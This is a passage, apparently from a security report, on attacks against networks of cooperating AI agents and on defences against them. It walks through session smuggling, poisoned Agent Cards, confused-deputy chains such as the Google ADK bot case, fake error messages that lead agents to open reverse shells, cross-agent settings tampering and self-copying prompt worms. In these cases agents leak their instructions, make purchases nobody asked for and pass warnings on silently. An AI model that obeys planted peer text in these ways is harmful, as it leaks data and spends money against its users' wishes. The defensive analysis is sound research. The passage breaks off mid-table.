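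The researchers wrote 19 scenarios set in companies, on a deep-sea expedition and in a Mars colony. They ran 1,488 conversations with four models and three frameworks for connecting agents, and set the custodian's trust in the seeker at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. They used two measures. The over-exposure rate is the share of conversations in which the custodian's final output contains anything beyond the necessary minimum. Authorization drift is the variance of this rate across the three trust levels. If the rates are r₁, r₂ and r₃ and their mean is m, then with equal weights

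drift = [(r₁ − m)² + (r₂ − m)² + (r₃ − m)²] / 3.

A drift of zero means that the trust setting made no difference. These are the results for the four models in AgentScope, the study's main framework:

| Model | Over-exposure at trust 0.1 | At 0.5 | At 0.9 | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% | 0.0243 |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% | 0.0268 |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% | 0.0310 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 71% | 0.0783 |

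The framework also mattered. With DeepSeek in AutoGen, the custodian's leak rate was already 38% at the lowest trust level and rose only to 56%, so drift was low even though the custodian leaked more at every level than it did in AgentScope. The paper treats drift as a slope but measures it as a variance, which can't show direction. One AutoGen scenario therefore counts as drift even though the rate fell from 80% to 40% as trust rose.

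Part of the main result follows from the design. Besides describing the seeker as reliable, the trust setting changes how strictly the custodian refuses or verifies requests and how much detail it adds, so custodians with looser rules would be expected to reveal more. The leaks that remained under the strictest setting and the large differences between models are more informative.

The "paradox" in the title is that trust also helps agents finish their tasks, but the evidence for this benefit is weak. Xu and colleagues quote success rates for Llama of about 5%, 22% and 71%. These are the same three numbers as its over-exposure rates, and the paper cites the same chart for both.

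Over-exposure averaged 41% when the seeker made an urgent or out-of-scope request, but only 20% when it made an openly malicious one, such as impersonating someone. An attacker would therefore probably succeed more often by presenting a plausible problem than by trying an obvious trick.

### Session smuggling

Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, built an attack called agent session smuggling that uses this kind of plausible request. A2A lets a remote agent ask for more information before it finishes a task, as honest agents often need to. In the attack, a malicious agent uses these extra turns to send the client questions or instructions unrelated to the task. It then returns the expected answer, so a user who sees only that answer has no sign that anything else happened.

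The team showed this with a financial assistant that serves a user and a research assistant that belongs to the attacker. In the first demonstration, the user looks up an investment portfolio and then asks for news about the AI market. The financial assistant passes the news request to the research assistant, which replies with a series of harmless-looking clarification questions. The financial assistant answers them, and by the time the news summary arrives, it has revealed its system instructions, its list of tools, the format each tool expects and the user's earlier conversation. In its activity log, 17 rows of this exchange separate the news request from the summary.

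The second demonstration also starts with a request for news. This time the research assistant adds "processing requirements" to the task, which lead the financial assistant to buy ten shares with its stock-buying tool, though the user never asked for them. The attacker needs to know that the tool exists, but the first attack can reveal that. The user again gets the expected news summary.

The malicious agent runs on its own language model, so it can adapt each question to the previous answer, unlike a poisoned web page, whose text is fixed. Palo Alto Networks considers the attack less suited to MCP, whose servers usually handle each call separately and don't use a model to write their replies.

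The team says the attack does not reveal a flaw in A2A itself. Any protocol that lets agents hold a conversation and remember it would allow the same attack if one side trusts the other too readily. The team also says it has not seen the attack used outside its own tests. The two successful demonstrations show that the attack can work, but not how often it would. The risk is lower where one administrator controls all the agents, and higher in arrangements like the bearing purchase, where another firm runs the search agent.

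The search agent could try the same approach on the assistant by asking for the maximum budget to "narrow the search", which sounds helpful. If the assistant answers 5,000 euros, the attacker knows how high it can price a false offer.

### Instructions hidden in an Agent Card

An attacker can put instructions in the free-text description on an Agent Card. If the client's developer copies that description into the model's prompt, the instructions reach the model before any conversation begins.

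Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* traces such an attack through a simulated hotel booking. The host agent, which deals with the user, fetches and stores the cards of all the remote agents it knows about. One card has instructions hidden in its description. A user later asks for a hotel and gives a name, travel dates and payment details. The host builds a prompt from this request, all the stored cards and a list of its tools, and asks the model to plan the booking. The model plans to send the full booking, including the payment details, to a web address given in the poisoned card, and then to pass the task to the hotel agent. The host carries out both steps. Both are valid calls to approved tools, so nothing fails and the booking goes ahead.

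This attack works without the user choosing the malicious agent or seeing its card. Because the prompt contains every stored card, a poisoned card might also affect bookings sent to other agents, although Keysight's example doesn't test this.

In the abstract for his talk *One Agent to Rule Them All*, Cohen traces the same weakness to developers putting a card's text into the delegating agent's instructions. This puts a stranger's text under the label the model has learned to prioritize most. Cohen also claims that a malicious card can lead to data theft, phishing and the takeover of further agents without detection, but the abstract gives no results. Keysight, which sells a product that simulates the attack, also names no model and reports no success rate. These sources show how card poisoning works, but not how often it would succeed against current models.

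Card signatures don't stop a dishonest publisher, or prevent what Palo Alto Networks calls a rug pull, in which an agent behaves well until others rely on it and then changes its card. A client can reduce the risk by ignoring the card's free text and choosing peers by fixed fields, such as a skill identifier from an approved list. It can also limit which addresses its tools may contact. Keysight's host had a tool that could send data to any address and another that could run Python code, which gave the attacker almost as much freedom as a terminal would.

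### Labelling peer text as data

The most direct defence is to tell the model which text came from a peer. The program puts markers around the text, and the system prompt tells the model to treat anything between them as information, never as an instruction. This adds almost no overhead. It works best where the client only wants facts, as when the assistant asks for a list of offers.

However, the markers are only text to the model, and it can still follow an instruction between them. Lupinacci and colleagues cite earlier research on self-copying prompts that proposed tagging messages from other models, and they describe such tags as insufficient on their own. The program must also remove any copies of the markers from the peer's text, or an attacker could close the marked section early and write instructions after it.

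Labelling is less useful for an agent whose job is to carry out requests. The payment agent can't treat a payment request purely as information. Its developer can require a fixed form with a supplier, an amount and an account number, and discard everything else. This keeps other instructions away from the model, but it doesn't ensure that the account number is right.

A developer can also check the model's actions after it has read the text. Lupinacci and colleagues propose, but have not yet tested, a separate program that intercepts each tool call and analyses it before it runs. They prefer fixed analysis methods to a second language model, because an attacker may deceive that model too.

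### Checking replies against the original task

Session smuggling works by leading a conversation away from its purpose. To detect this, Palo Alto Networks suggests that the client store a short description of the user's request at the start, compare each message from the remote agent with it, and end the session if the two no longer match. If the user asked for market news, for example, a request to buy shares or a question about the client's tools wouldn't match.

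The company calls this context grounding but gives no test results. How well it works will depend on how far a message may stray from the task before the client ends the session. A tight limit will cut off an honest agent that asks an unexpected but useful question, while a loose one lets an attacker move away from the task in small steps. An attack that stays on topic passes easily. If the assistant asked for bearing offers, for example, a list of them with a false account number fits the task.

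Xu and colleagues tested two other methods for protecting private information. One splits a secret among several custodians, so that a seeker must get pieces from a minimum number of them. The other adds a guardian agent that checks each answer before the custodian sends it. At the highest trust level, splitting reduced Llama's over-exposure rate, the share of conversations that revealed too much, from 71% to 38%, and the guardian reduced it to 36%. DeepSeek's rate fell less, from 50% to 39% with splitting and 40% with the guardian. At the lowest trust level, splitting raised the measured rate for both models, because the extra messages between custodians counted as slight exposure.

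### Scoring messages by the model's attention

He et al. try to detect untrustworthy messages from a model's internal activity instead of asking the model to judge them. As a language model reads a message, components called attention heads assign a weight to each earlier word or word fragment (a token). The weights roughly determine how much each token contributes to the next step of the calculation. The researchers found that untrustworthy messages tend to draw more attention than clean ones, and that different faults produce different patterns of attention.

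Their method, A-Trust, checks a message for six faults: false statements, contradictions, irrelevance, bias, unclear wording and poor language. To train it, they collected more than 20,000 messages that were either clean or had exactly one of these faults. For a message of n tokens, A-Trust calculates the geometric mean of the weights α₁ to αₙ that a head gives them, (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)^(1/n). It does this for every head in every layer and then averages over the layers. The monitoring model, Llama 3.1 8B, has 32 heads per layer, so each message becomes a list of 32 numbers. A simple statistical model for each fault turns this list into a probability, and the system blocks the message if any probability exceeds its threshold.

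In tests with four kinds of attack, four sets of questions and three ways of connecting the agents, A-Trust caught 77.1% to 90.4% of malicious messages. It also flagged 6.7% to 9.6% of messages in runs without an attack. When asked to rate the messages, GPT-4o caught fewer than 70% of the malicious ones and took nearly 12 seconds per message, compared with 0.41 seconds for A-Trust. The researchers see this as a sign that a model's attention contains information its answers leave out. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't show it for either model, because they measured attention in Llama and took the answers from GPT-4o.

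A-Trust made the attacks much less effective. In one set-up, an attacker who altered messages between agents made the system refuse 94.6% of physics questions, and A-Trust cut this to 23.5%. The success rates for the other attacks are the share of wrong answers, including mistakes the agents would have made anyway. On the same questions, injected errors raised the share of wrong answers from 39.6% to 74.5%, and A-Trust lowered it to 49.1%.

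The system also removes an agent after flagging more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries. This rule caught every attacker in the tests and removed no honest agents. The altered-message attack then succeeded between 0.8% and 2.5% of the time.

These attackers misbehaved persistently, though. A patient agent that sent honest offers for months and then one false account number would never come close to the 80% limit. He et al. discuss attackers who know about the defence but did not test any. They argue that such an attacker would need access to the monitoring system to practise against it. This seems too optimistic, because they have published their code and anyone can download the model it uses, so an attacker could practise on a copy.

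The six faults also omit the most important question here, whether the sender should be giving this instruction at all. A request to pay for 500 bearings can be clear, relevant, consistent and well written and still name the attacker's account. Only the check for false statements could catch it, and that was A-Trust's least reliable check. Used alone on the training data, it wrongly flagged a third of the messages that had no factual error, so A-Trust adds a web search for uncertain cases. A web search might not help with bank details, especially if the attacker has put the same false details on the supplier's website.

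For actions that could do serious harm, Palo Alto Networks recommends asking a person through a channel the model can't influence, such as a notification that a separate program sends to the user's phone. This would have stopped the purchase of the ten shares, because the user would have known she hadn't ordered any. It might not stop the false payment for bearings, because the employee did order them and the price is within her limit. To catch the fraud, she would have to compare the account number with one she got from somewhere other than the search agent.

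## How a request gains authority as agents pass it on

The false account number first appears on a stranger's web page. Each agent passes it on under its own name, and the next agent checks that name without learning that the number came from the web page. The result is a transfer from the company's own account.

### The confused deputy in the bearing purchase

A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using permissions the attacker lacks. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a computer shared by many customers. The compiler could write to a protected directory because it kept its usage statistics there. Customers could also name a file for its debugging output. One customer gave the name of the billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The customer had no right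 to change this file, but the compiler did, and it used the same right whether it was keeping its own statistics or doing what a customer asked.

Suppose that in the bearing purchase, the search agent reads on a supplier's page that a 500-euro deposit to a certain account reserves the stock. The payment agent should refuse if the search agent asks it directly for this money, but the request can also reach it through other agents.

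| Step | What the text has become | Apparent sender | What that sender may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker posts the page | A sentence on a website | The website | Nothing |
| The search agent returns its offers | A condition of sale in a list | The search agent | Report offers |
| The assistant asks for payment | An order to pay 500 euros | The purchasing assistant | Order payments of up to 5,000 euros |
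| The payment agent contacts the bank | A transfer | The finance department | Move money from the company's account |

The search agent's list doesn't show where the deposit request came from. The deposit appears as one condition among several, and the assistant can't tell whether the search agent copied it from a website or agreed it with the supplier. The request gains its authority one step later, because the assistant has the right to order payments and the search agent doesn't.

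Both of the company's agents act as deputies here. The assistant contributes its right to order payments, and the payment agent contributes its access to the bank account. A stricter login wouldn't help, since the assistant did send the request. Promptfoo's *Agent Confused Deputy Escalation*, an entry in a database of language model weaknesses, attributes the problem to missing access rules between agents. A trusted agent accepts a plain-language request without checking where it came from.

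### False error messages that redirect a system

An attacker can also use a web page to choose which agent acts next. Many multi-agent systems have an orchestrator, an agent that divides the user's task among other agents and chooses the next step based on their reports. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes data in those reports, such as the contents of a file, from metadata, such as error messages and progress notes, which the orchestrator uses to decide what to do. Both arrive as text, so an attacker can write data that looks like metadata.

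In the simplest version, a user asks to see a file. The file begins with a fake security error, with instructions to run the file as a Python program to get permission to view it, followed by a Python program. The file-reading agent reports the error, and the orchestrator tells the code-running agent to run the file. This opens a reverse shell, a connection through which the attacker can run commands on the user's computer.

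The paper describes a run of the system as a chain of actions, a₁ → a₂ → … → aₙ. A hijacking attack is a document, d′. If an agent reads it at step k, every action from step k + 1 to the end is one the attacker specified. Up to step k, the agents do only what the user wanted.

Triedman and colleagues tested three frameworks for building such systems. They ran AutoGen with three coordination methods: Magentic-One, whose orchestrator keeps a written list of tasks; Selector, whose orchestrator has no list; and Round-Robin, in which agents take turns in a fixed order. In the main test, the user asked for a web page that led the system to download a second, malicious file. Each figure below is the share of 60 runs in which the system ran the attacker's code.

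| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper gives average success rates of 45% to 64% for these results. Simple averages of the rows are higher, at 48.5% to 76.5%, so the individual figures are a better guide.

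The GPT-4o results are the most informative. Systems built on GPT-4o refused 72% of users' direct requests for a reverse shell and never opened one, but they executed the same kind of code in 58% to 90% of runs when it came from the web page. The Gemini models refused none of the direct requests, so their results are less informative about the effect of routing a request through other agents.

Agents also dropped or disregarded warnings as they passed work on. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported only success to the orchestrator, which then ordered the coding agent to run the code. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program. The file-reading agent wrote one instead, with a comment saying not to execute it, and the code-running agent executed it.

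The attack can also steal data, though less reliably. On Crew AI, the only framework of the three that supports extra sources of user data, the researchers tried to make the agents assemble a profile of the user, download a script and send the profile to the attacker. This succeeded in 3% to 65% of runs, depending on the models and whether the instructions came from a local file or the web.

Triedman and colleagues present this as a new kind of attack, distinct from prompt injection, partly because three injection templates from earlier research almost never worked on the same systems. That comparison is a little unfair. They wrote their false errors for systems that try to work around errors, whereas the templates came from research on single agents. The baselines also don't include a single agent that receives the same false error and has its own tool for running code. Without that test,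 it's hard to say how much of the success comes from passing text between agents rather than from a well-chosen false error.

All four models date from 2024. ThreatCluster summarises a more recent paper on ten agent-based tools for security testing, run with six models including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Planted code ran inside the worker agent's environment in 97.8% of completed runs, and the paper describes how an attacker could then move from the worker to the orchestrator. Fetching and running unfamiliar code is close to the normal work of such tools, so a purchasing assistant might do much better. Still, the result is no reason to think newer models have solved the problem by themselves.

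### A public agent that could start a privileged one

The clearest case outside a research framework comes from Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) for Python, which developers use to build agents. Google keeps the kit's code on the code-hosting site GitHub, where anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request. The project used AI agents to sort pull requests and to help its maintainers, who decide what goes into the code.

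Lisichkin (2026), in *I'll Just Call You*, a report from the security company Pillar Security, found that an outsider could use the sorting agent to start a more powerful one:

1. The outsider opens a pull request whose description includes a "note for triage". The note asks for a comment that begins with "@gemini-cli", followed by the outsider's instructions.
2. The sorting agent reads the description and posts the comment from its account, adk-bot.
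3. A dispatch program checks that the comment's author is someone the project trusts. Google had set up adk-bot as a user with collaborator status, so the comment passes.
4. The dispatch program starts the maintainers' agent with the text of the comment as its prompt.

The sorting agent ignored Lisichkin's early attempts because its system prompt told it to follow the project's contributor guidelines. It complied once the note presented the comment as a routine step under those guidelines.

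The maintainers' agent was supposed to have a limited set of GitHub tools, but a missing setting let it run any shell command. It also had a token that an attacker could use to edit other people's comments and record approvals from GitHub's own automation account. Lisichkin worked out how to use this access to make a malicious pull request look as if a trusted person had asked for a review and an automated reviewer had approved it. Google paid no reward because a maintainer would still have had to merge the change, but it credited Lisichkin and tightened the project's settings.

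A few days after the discovery, Google added another pair of agents with a similar weakness. One analysed issues, the problem reports that anyone can file. The other wrote code to fix an issue when a trusted person commented "/adk-issue-fix". The first agent also posted as adk-bot, so an attacker could get it to write that comment. The second agent could run only commands that began with `git` or `gh`, two standard tools for working with code, but `git` has options that run other programs. An outsider who filed an issue could therefore run any command on the machine and copy the keys stored there, including adk-bot's long-lived token and a key to a Google Cloud project.

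It is unclear how much damage those keys could have done. Lisichkin couldn't determine from outside whether the token allowed someone to change the main code directly. Google said code from the repository had to pass an internal import and review step before entering its codebase. It confirmed that the cloud key gave access to its Vertex AI service, among other things, in a project used only for managing GitHub. Google had removed the affected automation by 2 July and confirmed the fix on 21 July.

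Pillar Security calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. The vulnerable set-up was in production, but Lisichkin tested the chain through the sorting agent in a copy that Pillar had built. PointGuard AI's *Google ADK Lets Low-Trust Agents Influence Privileged Automation* notes that nobody has confirmed an attack on the production system. But other people had been trying prompt injections on the project's agents, and one researcher had already made the sorting agent post a harmless marker.

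*My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes an earlier flaw in which an attacker could take over the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, with a single public issue. Restricting a powerful agent to trusted users is a sensible response to that kind of flaw. The ADK project had such a restriction, but it had also given trusted status to another agent that read text from strangers.

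### Settings files as a channel between agents

One agent can also gain another's permissions without sending it a message. Many programmers use two coding agents on the same project, for example to have one check the other's work. In Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, security researcher Johann Rehberger shows how an attacker can use GitHub Copilot to take over Claude Code through files the two agents share.

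The attack begins with a prompt injection in something Copilot reads. Copilot then adds a malicious MCP server to Claude Code's settings file. The next time the programmer starts Claude Code, it loads these settings and runs the attacker's code. Claude Code can then change Copilot's settings.

Ordinary program code loads Claude Code's settings, so this works even if the model has been trained to distrust its peers. The mistake is to treat a file as the programmer's own instructions when another agent can write to it.

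In September 2025, Willison (2025) linked to the finding and explained why existing defences did not stop the attack. After earlier attacks in which an agent loosened its own restrictions, careful developers had stopped agents from editing their own settings. That protection fails when several agents on one computer can edit each other's settings. Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, independently found the same attack and showed that it still worked as agents got better at protecting themselves.

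Rehberger recommends keeping each agent's settings where other agents can't reach them, and asking the user before an agent writes to any hidden file or folder. He reported the attack to Microsoft, which decided it wasn't severe enough to fix immediately but said it might improve its protections. His evidence is a recorded demonstration, and he reports no victims.

### Protocol pivoting

In *Protocol Pivoting*, a preprint from May 2026, independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin proposes the title term as a name for multi-step attacks that move between agent protocols. The attacker gets in through one protocol, exploits the trust between protocols, and gains abilities available only through another. For example, an agent might pick up malicious text through MCP and pass it over A2A to an agent with more permissions. An attacker might also impersonate an agent over A2A to influence which tools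 another agent uses over MCP. Mohiuddin argues that the designers of each protocol planned its security as if it ran alone.

In October, news organisations reported that Mohiuddin had demonstrated attacks on real systems. *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026), a Russian report, lists systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the security company Rapid7, a French government digital agency and the US federal government. Typically, one agent receives a malicious instruction and passes it on as ordinary work, and the next agent carries it out because it trusts an internal sender.

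The flaw with the most published detail is in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to databases. According to Infobae, an attacker could manipulate a parameter to make the tool send requests to an internal service. The tool followed redirects to internal addresses without checking them properly. This is called server-side request forgery, and the tool is itself a confused deputy because it can reach addresses that the attacker can't. The flaw scored 8 out of 10 for severity. Google now restricts the tool to permitted address ranges and blocks unsafe ones. Rapid7's flaw scored only 2.7, and the company fixed it in September.

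The Google flaw is serious, but it is weak evidence for pivoting because the tool would have failed in the same way if an ordinary program had supplied the address. Neither news report traces an attack step by step from MCP into A2A at any of the named organisations or mentions any use of the flaws outside Mohiuddin's tests.

Mohiuddin (2026) also overstates his case against MCP's designers when he claims, in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, that the MCP specification sets no binding security requirements. The protocol's login procedure includes some, such as a rule about which server may receive a client's credentials. His claim is more defensible if he means that these requirements don't cover what happens to a request after an agent passes it on.

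Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec, who has also studied attacks on MCP, objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection. He has a good point about how these attacks begin, since the ADK attack started with a pull request and Rehberger's with text that Copilot read. Both would have failed against a model that never followed planted instructions.

Prompt injection explains only how the attacker gets in. How much the attacker can do depends on which other agents the first one can trigger, and developers can limit that even if the model keeps obeying planted text. If Google had denied adk-bot collaborator status, the sorting agent could have posted the attacker's comment without triggering another agent. "Confused deputy" describes this part of the problem better than "protocol pivoting" because neither attack needed a second agent protocol. The ADK attack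 passed from agent to agent through GitHub comments, and Rehberger's through a settings file.

### Tokens that lose permissions at each step

The payment agent is a dangerous deputy partly because it uses the same permissions for everyone. Suppose the finance department has given it one bank credential that allows payments of up to 20,000 euros a day to any account. The bank can see that the payment agent ordered a transfer, but not who asked the agent to make it.

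A delegation token identifies the user and the agent acting for her, and lists what the agent may do for a particular task. When the agent hands part of the task to another agent, the token it passes along can have only the same permissions or fewer. If P₀ is the set of actions the user has allowed, and P₁ and P₂ are the sets in the tokens passed to later agents, then P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂. The search agent's token would allow it only to look up offers.

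Developers can use an existing OAuth extension called token exchange, in which an agent trades the token it received for a new one that names both the user and the agent now acting for her. The extension doesn't guarantee that the new token has narrower permissions than the old one, so the company has to set that rule on the server that issues the tokens.

Another kind of token, the macaroon, which Google engineers and others described in 2014, has the rule built into its mathematics. The issuer computes a code s₀ from a secret key and the token's identifier. To add a restriction r₁, the holder computes

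s₁ = HMAC(s₀, r₁),

where HMAC is a function that mixes a key with a text and that nobody can practically reverse. The holder then passes on the restriction and s₁, but keeps s₀. The next agent can add a restriction of its own by computing s₂ from s₁. To remove r₁ it would need s₀, which it has never seen. The issuer knows the secret key, so it can recompute the whole chain and detect any tampering.

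In the purchase, the employee's token allows payments totaling up to 5,000 euros for this order. After choosing an offer, the assistant narrows the token to 4,200 euros and one account, then passes it to the payment agent.

| What the payment agent receives | With the shared credential | With the narrowed token |
|---|---|---|
| A request to pay the real supplier 4,200 euros | Pays | Pays |
| A request to pay the attacker 18,000 euros | Pays | Bank refuses |
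| A request for a 500-euro deposit to the attacker on top of the order | Pays | Bank refuses |
| A request for 4,200 euros to the attacker's account, which the assistant copied from a false offer before narrowing the token | Pays | Pays |
| Largest loss | 20,000 euros a day until someone notices | 4,200 euros |

The token limits the loss but doesn't prevent the original fraud, because the assistant wrote the attacker's account number into the restriction. If the attacker controlled the assistant, he could use the employee's full 5,000 euros.

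These limits hold only if the bank, or a payment program outside the model, enforces them. If the payment agent's model checks the token, an attacker can try to persuade the model to ignore the limits. The old credential must also be removed. The ADK project's fixing agent ran with a declared list of permissions, but that list applied to a temporary token. The agent used adk-bot's long-lived token instead, so the list didn't limit what it could do.

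A token also can't express everything the employee intended. UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* describes a broader check that Google Cloud now uses in its agent platform. Before a tool call runs, the system compares it with the user's intent and with rules written in plain language. The check could catch a deposit nobody asked for, but not a false account number in a payment the employee expects.

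### Keeping the origin attached

The payment agent can catch the false account number only if the payment request shows that the number came from a website. The search agent could attach the web address and the time it read the page to each item in its list, and the assistant would have to copy these details into the request. The payment agent could then follow a simple rule, such as paying only accounts in the finance department's register and holding everything else for a person to check.

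The difficulty is that a language model rewrites what it reads. Once the assistant's model has read an offer, the offer may influence anything it writes afterwards, including text that seems to be about something else. The cautious rule is to give each output the lowest trust level of any input that the model had in its context:

trust(output) = min(trust(input₁), …, trust(inputₙ)).

Giving a request the trust level of the least trusted source the assistant has read is safe but quickly becomes impractical. The assistant has to read websites' offers to choose one, so all its payment requests, including the honest ones, would get the trust level of a website. Developers can avoid some of this by keeping important values away from the model. The model picks "offer 3", and ordinary code copies the account number and its record of origin from offer 3 into the request. The record then correctly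 shows where the number came from, even if the offer misled the model into choosing it.

A record of origin is also only as reliable as whoever wrote it. A search agent that an attacker has taken over can label a false account number as coming from the finance department's register, so the payment agent should check the register directly. In the ADK case, GitHub accurately recorded that adk-bot posted the comments, but the record left out the stranger whose text adk-bot had copied. To stop the attack, the dispatch program would have needed information about who wrote the pull request that the sorting agent was reading.

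### Confirmation that the model cannot forge

When the origin of a request remains doubtful, the company can ask a person. This works only if the agents can't forge the person's answer or change what she sees before answering. The ADK project required approval from a trusted person before its more powerful agents started work, but the approval was a comment, and adk-bot could post comments. Lisichkin advises that no agent should be able to start a more privileged one without a control that a prompt injection can't forge.

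A notification on the user's phone, like the one that would have stopped the unwanted share purchase, avoids this problem. Security engineers call this out-of-band confirmation. In the bearing purchase, the payment agent submits its transfer to a program that contains no language model. This program reads the amount, payee and account number from the transfer itself and sends them to the employee's phone. If she approves, the program carries out that exact transfer, and any later change cancels the approval. European rules already require something similar for most online payments. The customer has to see the amount and payee, and her approval is valid only for those.

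The agents shouldn't write the explanation on the screen. An agent that has read the attacker's page could describe the payee as "your usual supplier", and the employee might approve without looking at the number. Lisichkin's forged review trail would have worked on a maintainer in much the same way. She still had to decide whether to merge, but the attacker would have controlled the evidence she saw.

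To check a new supplier's account number independently, the employee could call a phone number from a trade register. She shouldn't use the number in the offer, because the attacker may have supplied that too.

Calling to confirm a payment takes time, and people who have to approve every small payment soon stop reading the requests. A company might ask for confirmation only above 1,000 euros, but an attacker who learned of this limit could split 4,200 euros into five payments of 840 euros. Requiring confirmation for the first payment to any new account closes this gap without adding a check to routine orders from known suppliers.

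## How malicious instructions spread through a network of agents

In the bearing purchase, the false account number causes harm once, when the payment agent sends the money, because the text includes no instruction for agents to pass it on. But the attacker could add a line to the supplier's page instructing each agent that reads the offer to attach the same "supplier notice" to its own lists, orders and notes. If agents comply, the notice can reach companies whose agents have never visited the page.

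A message has to get through four steps to spread like this. An agent reads it, and the agent's model obeys it, as models often do with text from a peer. The agent then copies it, along with the request to copy it, into something it writes, such as a message, a shared file or its own memory. Finally, another agent that hasn't seen the message reads the copy. The spread can stop at any step. The search agent might shorten the notice to "special conditions apply", which drops the request to copy. The payment agent might obey the notice in full but write only to the bank, where no other agent will read it.

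### A simple model of spread

Call an agent infected if it has obeyed the message and now passes it on. Suppose each infected agent contacts k peers, and each peer has a probability p of obeying the message and forwarding it in turn. The expected number of new infections per infected agent is

R = k × p.

The reproduction number, R, which epidemiologists also use for diseases, is the average number of agents that one infected agent infects in the next round. The average number of new infections is then R² in the round after that and Rⁿ in round n.

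With k = 5 and p = 0.30, R is 1.5 and the outbreak can grow, with an average of about 58 new infections in the tenth round. With p = 0.15, R is 0.75 and the outbreak dies out. Its average total size, counting the first agent, is 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4. An outbreak can keep growing only if p is above 1/k, which is 0.20 here.

These are averages, and chance matters a good deal in the first few rounds. Even when R is 1.5, all five peers ignore the first infected agent 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and about a third of outbreaks die out by chance. So a company can't conclude from one attack dying out that its R is below 1.

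### Where the model fails

In this model, each peer gets only one chance to obey, but agents that work together exchange many messages. If p is 0.15 per message and an infected agent writes to each of its five peers three times, the chance that a given peer obeys at least once is 1 − 0.85³, or 39%, and R rises to 1.9. These estimates are probably too high, since an agent that refused once may refuse again for the same reason. In a small team, repeated contact also slows an outbreak later on, because the infected agents soon have only each other left to write to.

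Using the average number of peers can also underestimate spread when a few agents are hubs. Suppose 90 agents each exchange messages with 2 peers and another 10 each exchange messages with 20. The average is 3.8 peers, so with p = 0.20 the formula gives R = 0.76. But the ten hubs hold more than half of all the connections, so a message is more likely to reach one of them than one of the other 90 agents. If the connections are otherwise random, a newly infected agent has about 10.5 further peers on average, and R is about 2.1. For this reason, *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) points to models that derive the threshold from a matrix of interactions between agents instead of an average. The supplier-search agent is a hub if it works for hundreds of companies.

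The third assumption, that peers succeed or fail independently, does not hold for agents built on the same model, because they share its weaknesses. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a review of 15 academic schemes for trading with language models, found that 12 ran on the GPT-4 family. If half of all networks use a model that follows a certain message 30% of the time and the other half use one that never does, the average p is 0.15. That average looks safe, but the message can still spread to a growing number of agents in half of the networks.

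### The first self-copying prompts

In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built the first well-known example of a malicious prompt that copies itself from one AI assistant to another. They called it Morris II, after the worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. It targeted an email assistant that stores incoming messages and looks up relevant ones when drafting a new email. The poisoned email contains text meant to override the assistant's other instructions, a request to reproduce the whole text in the output, and a harmful task such as adding private information to the draft. When the assistant looks up this email and obeys it, the draft carries the private information and a new copy of the prompt to the next assistant.

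*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the laboratory test used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one in five generated emails compromised a new assistant. At that rate, an infected assistant would have to write to more than five new assistants for the outbreak to grow. The researchers described the attack as "zero click" because the user doesn't have to open anything, but the assistant still has to store the email, retrieve it later and act on it.

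In Prompt Infection (Lee and Tiwari, 2024), agents within one system pass self-copying text directly to each other. Agent Smith used an image instead of text. In a simulation of up to a million agents that chatted in pairs, one poisoned image in one agent's memory spread to almost all of them.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) objects that the Morris II and Prompt Infection attacks were written by hand for particular applications and don't persist from one session to the next. The point about persistence fits Prompt Infection better, since a Morris II email stays in the assistant's store until someone deletes it.

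### Newer models and real platforms

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a worm on a private network of unmodified copies of OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents. OpenClaw has more than 40,000 active installations. It keeps an agent's standing instructions in files that it loads whenever the agent starts. The worm gets the agent to add malicious text to one of these files, so the text survives a restart, and the agent then passes it to other agents in shared chats.

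The worm succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models, three routes and three harmful tasks. The most reliable route, at 82%, was a malicious add-on that infected agents recommended to their peers. If the 63% rate held at each hop from one agent to the next, two uninfected peers per agent would be enough to push R above 1. But an infected agent could try more than once and argue with a reluctant peer, so 63% isn't the chance that a single message works. The worm also weakened over chains of up to five hops as models reworded it.

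*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested a case that was harder for the attacker. Each simulated person had an OpenClaw assistant with its own private memory, and the assistants couldn't contact each other but only read and wrote the documents that their users exchanged. The researchers put one poisoned document into each of 36 simulated workplaces and households with 3 to 12 assistants each, then put three into each of three larger networks of 30 assistants.

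| Model | Chance that an assistant takes up the goal after reading an infected document | Small networks: assistants that took up the attacker's goal | Small networks: assistants that also kept enough instructions to spread it | Networks of 30: assistants reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 38% | 32% | 60–80% |
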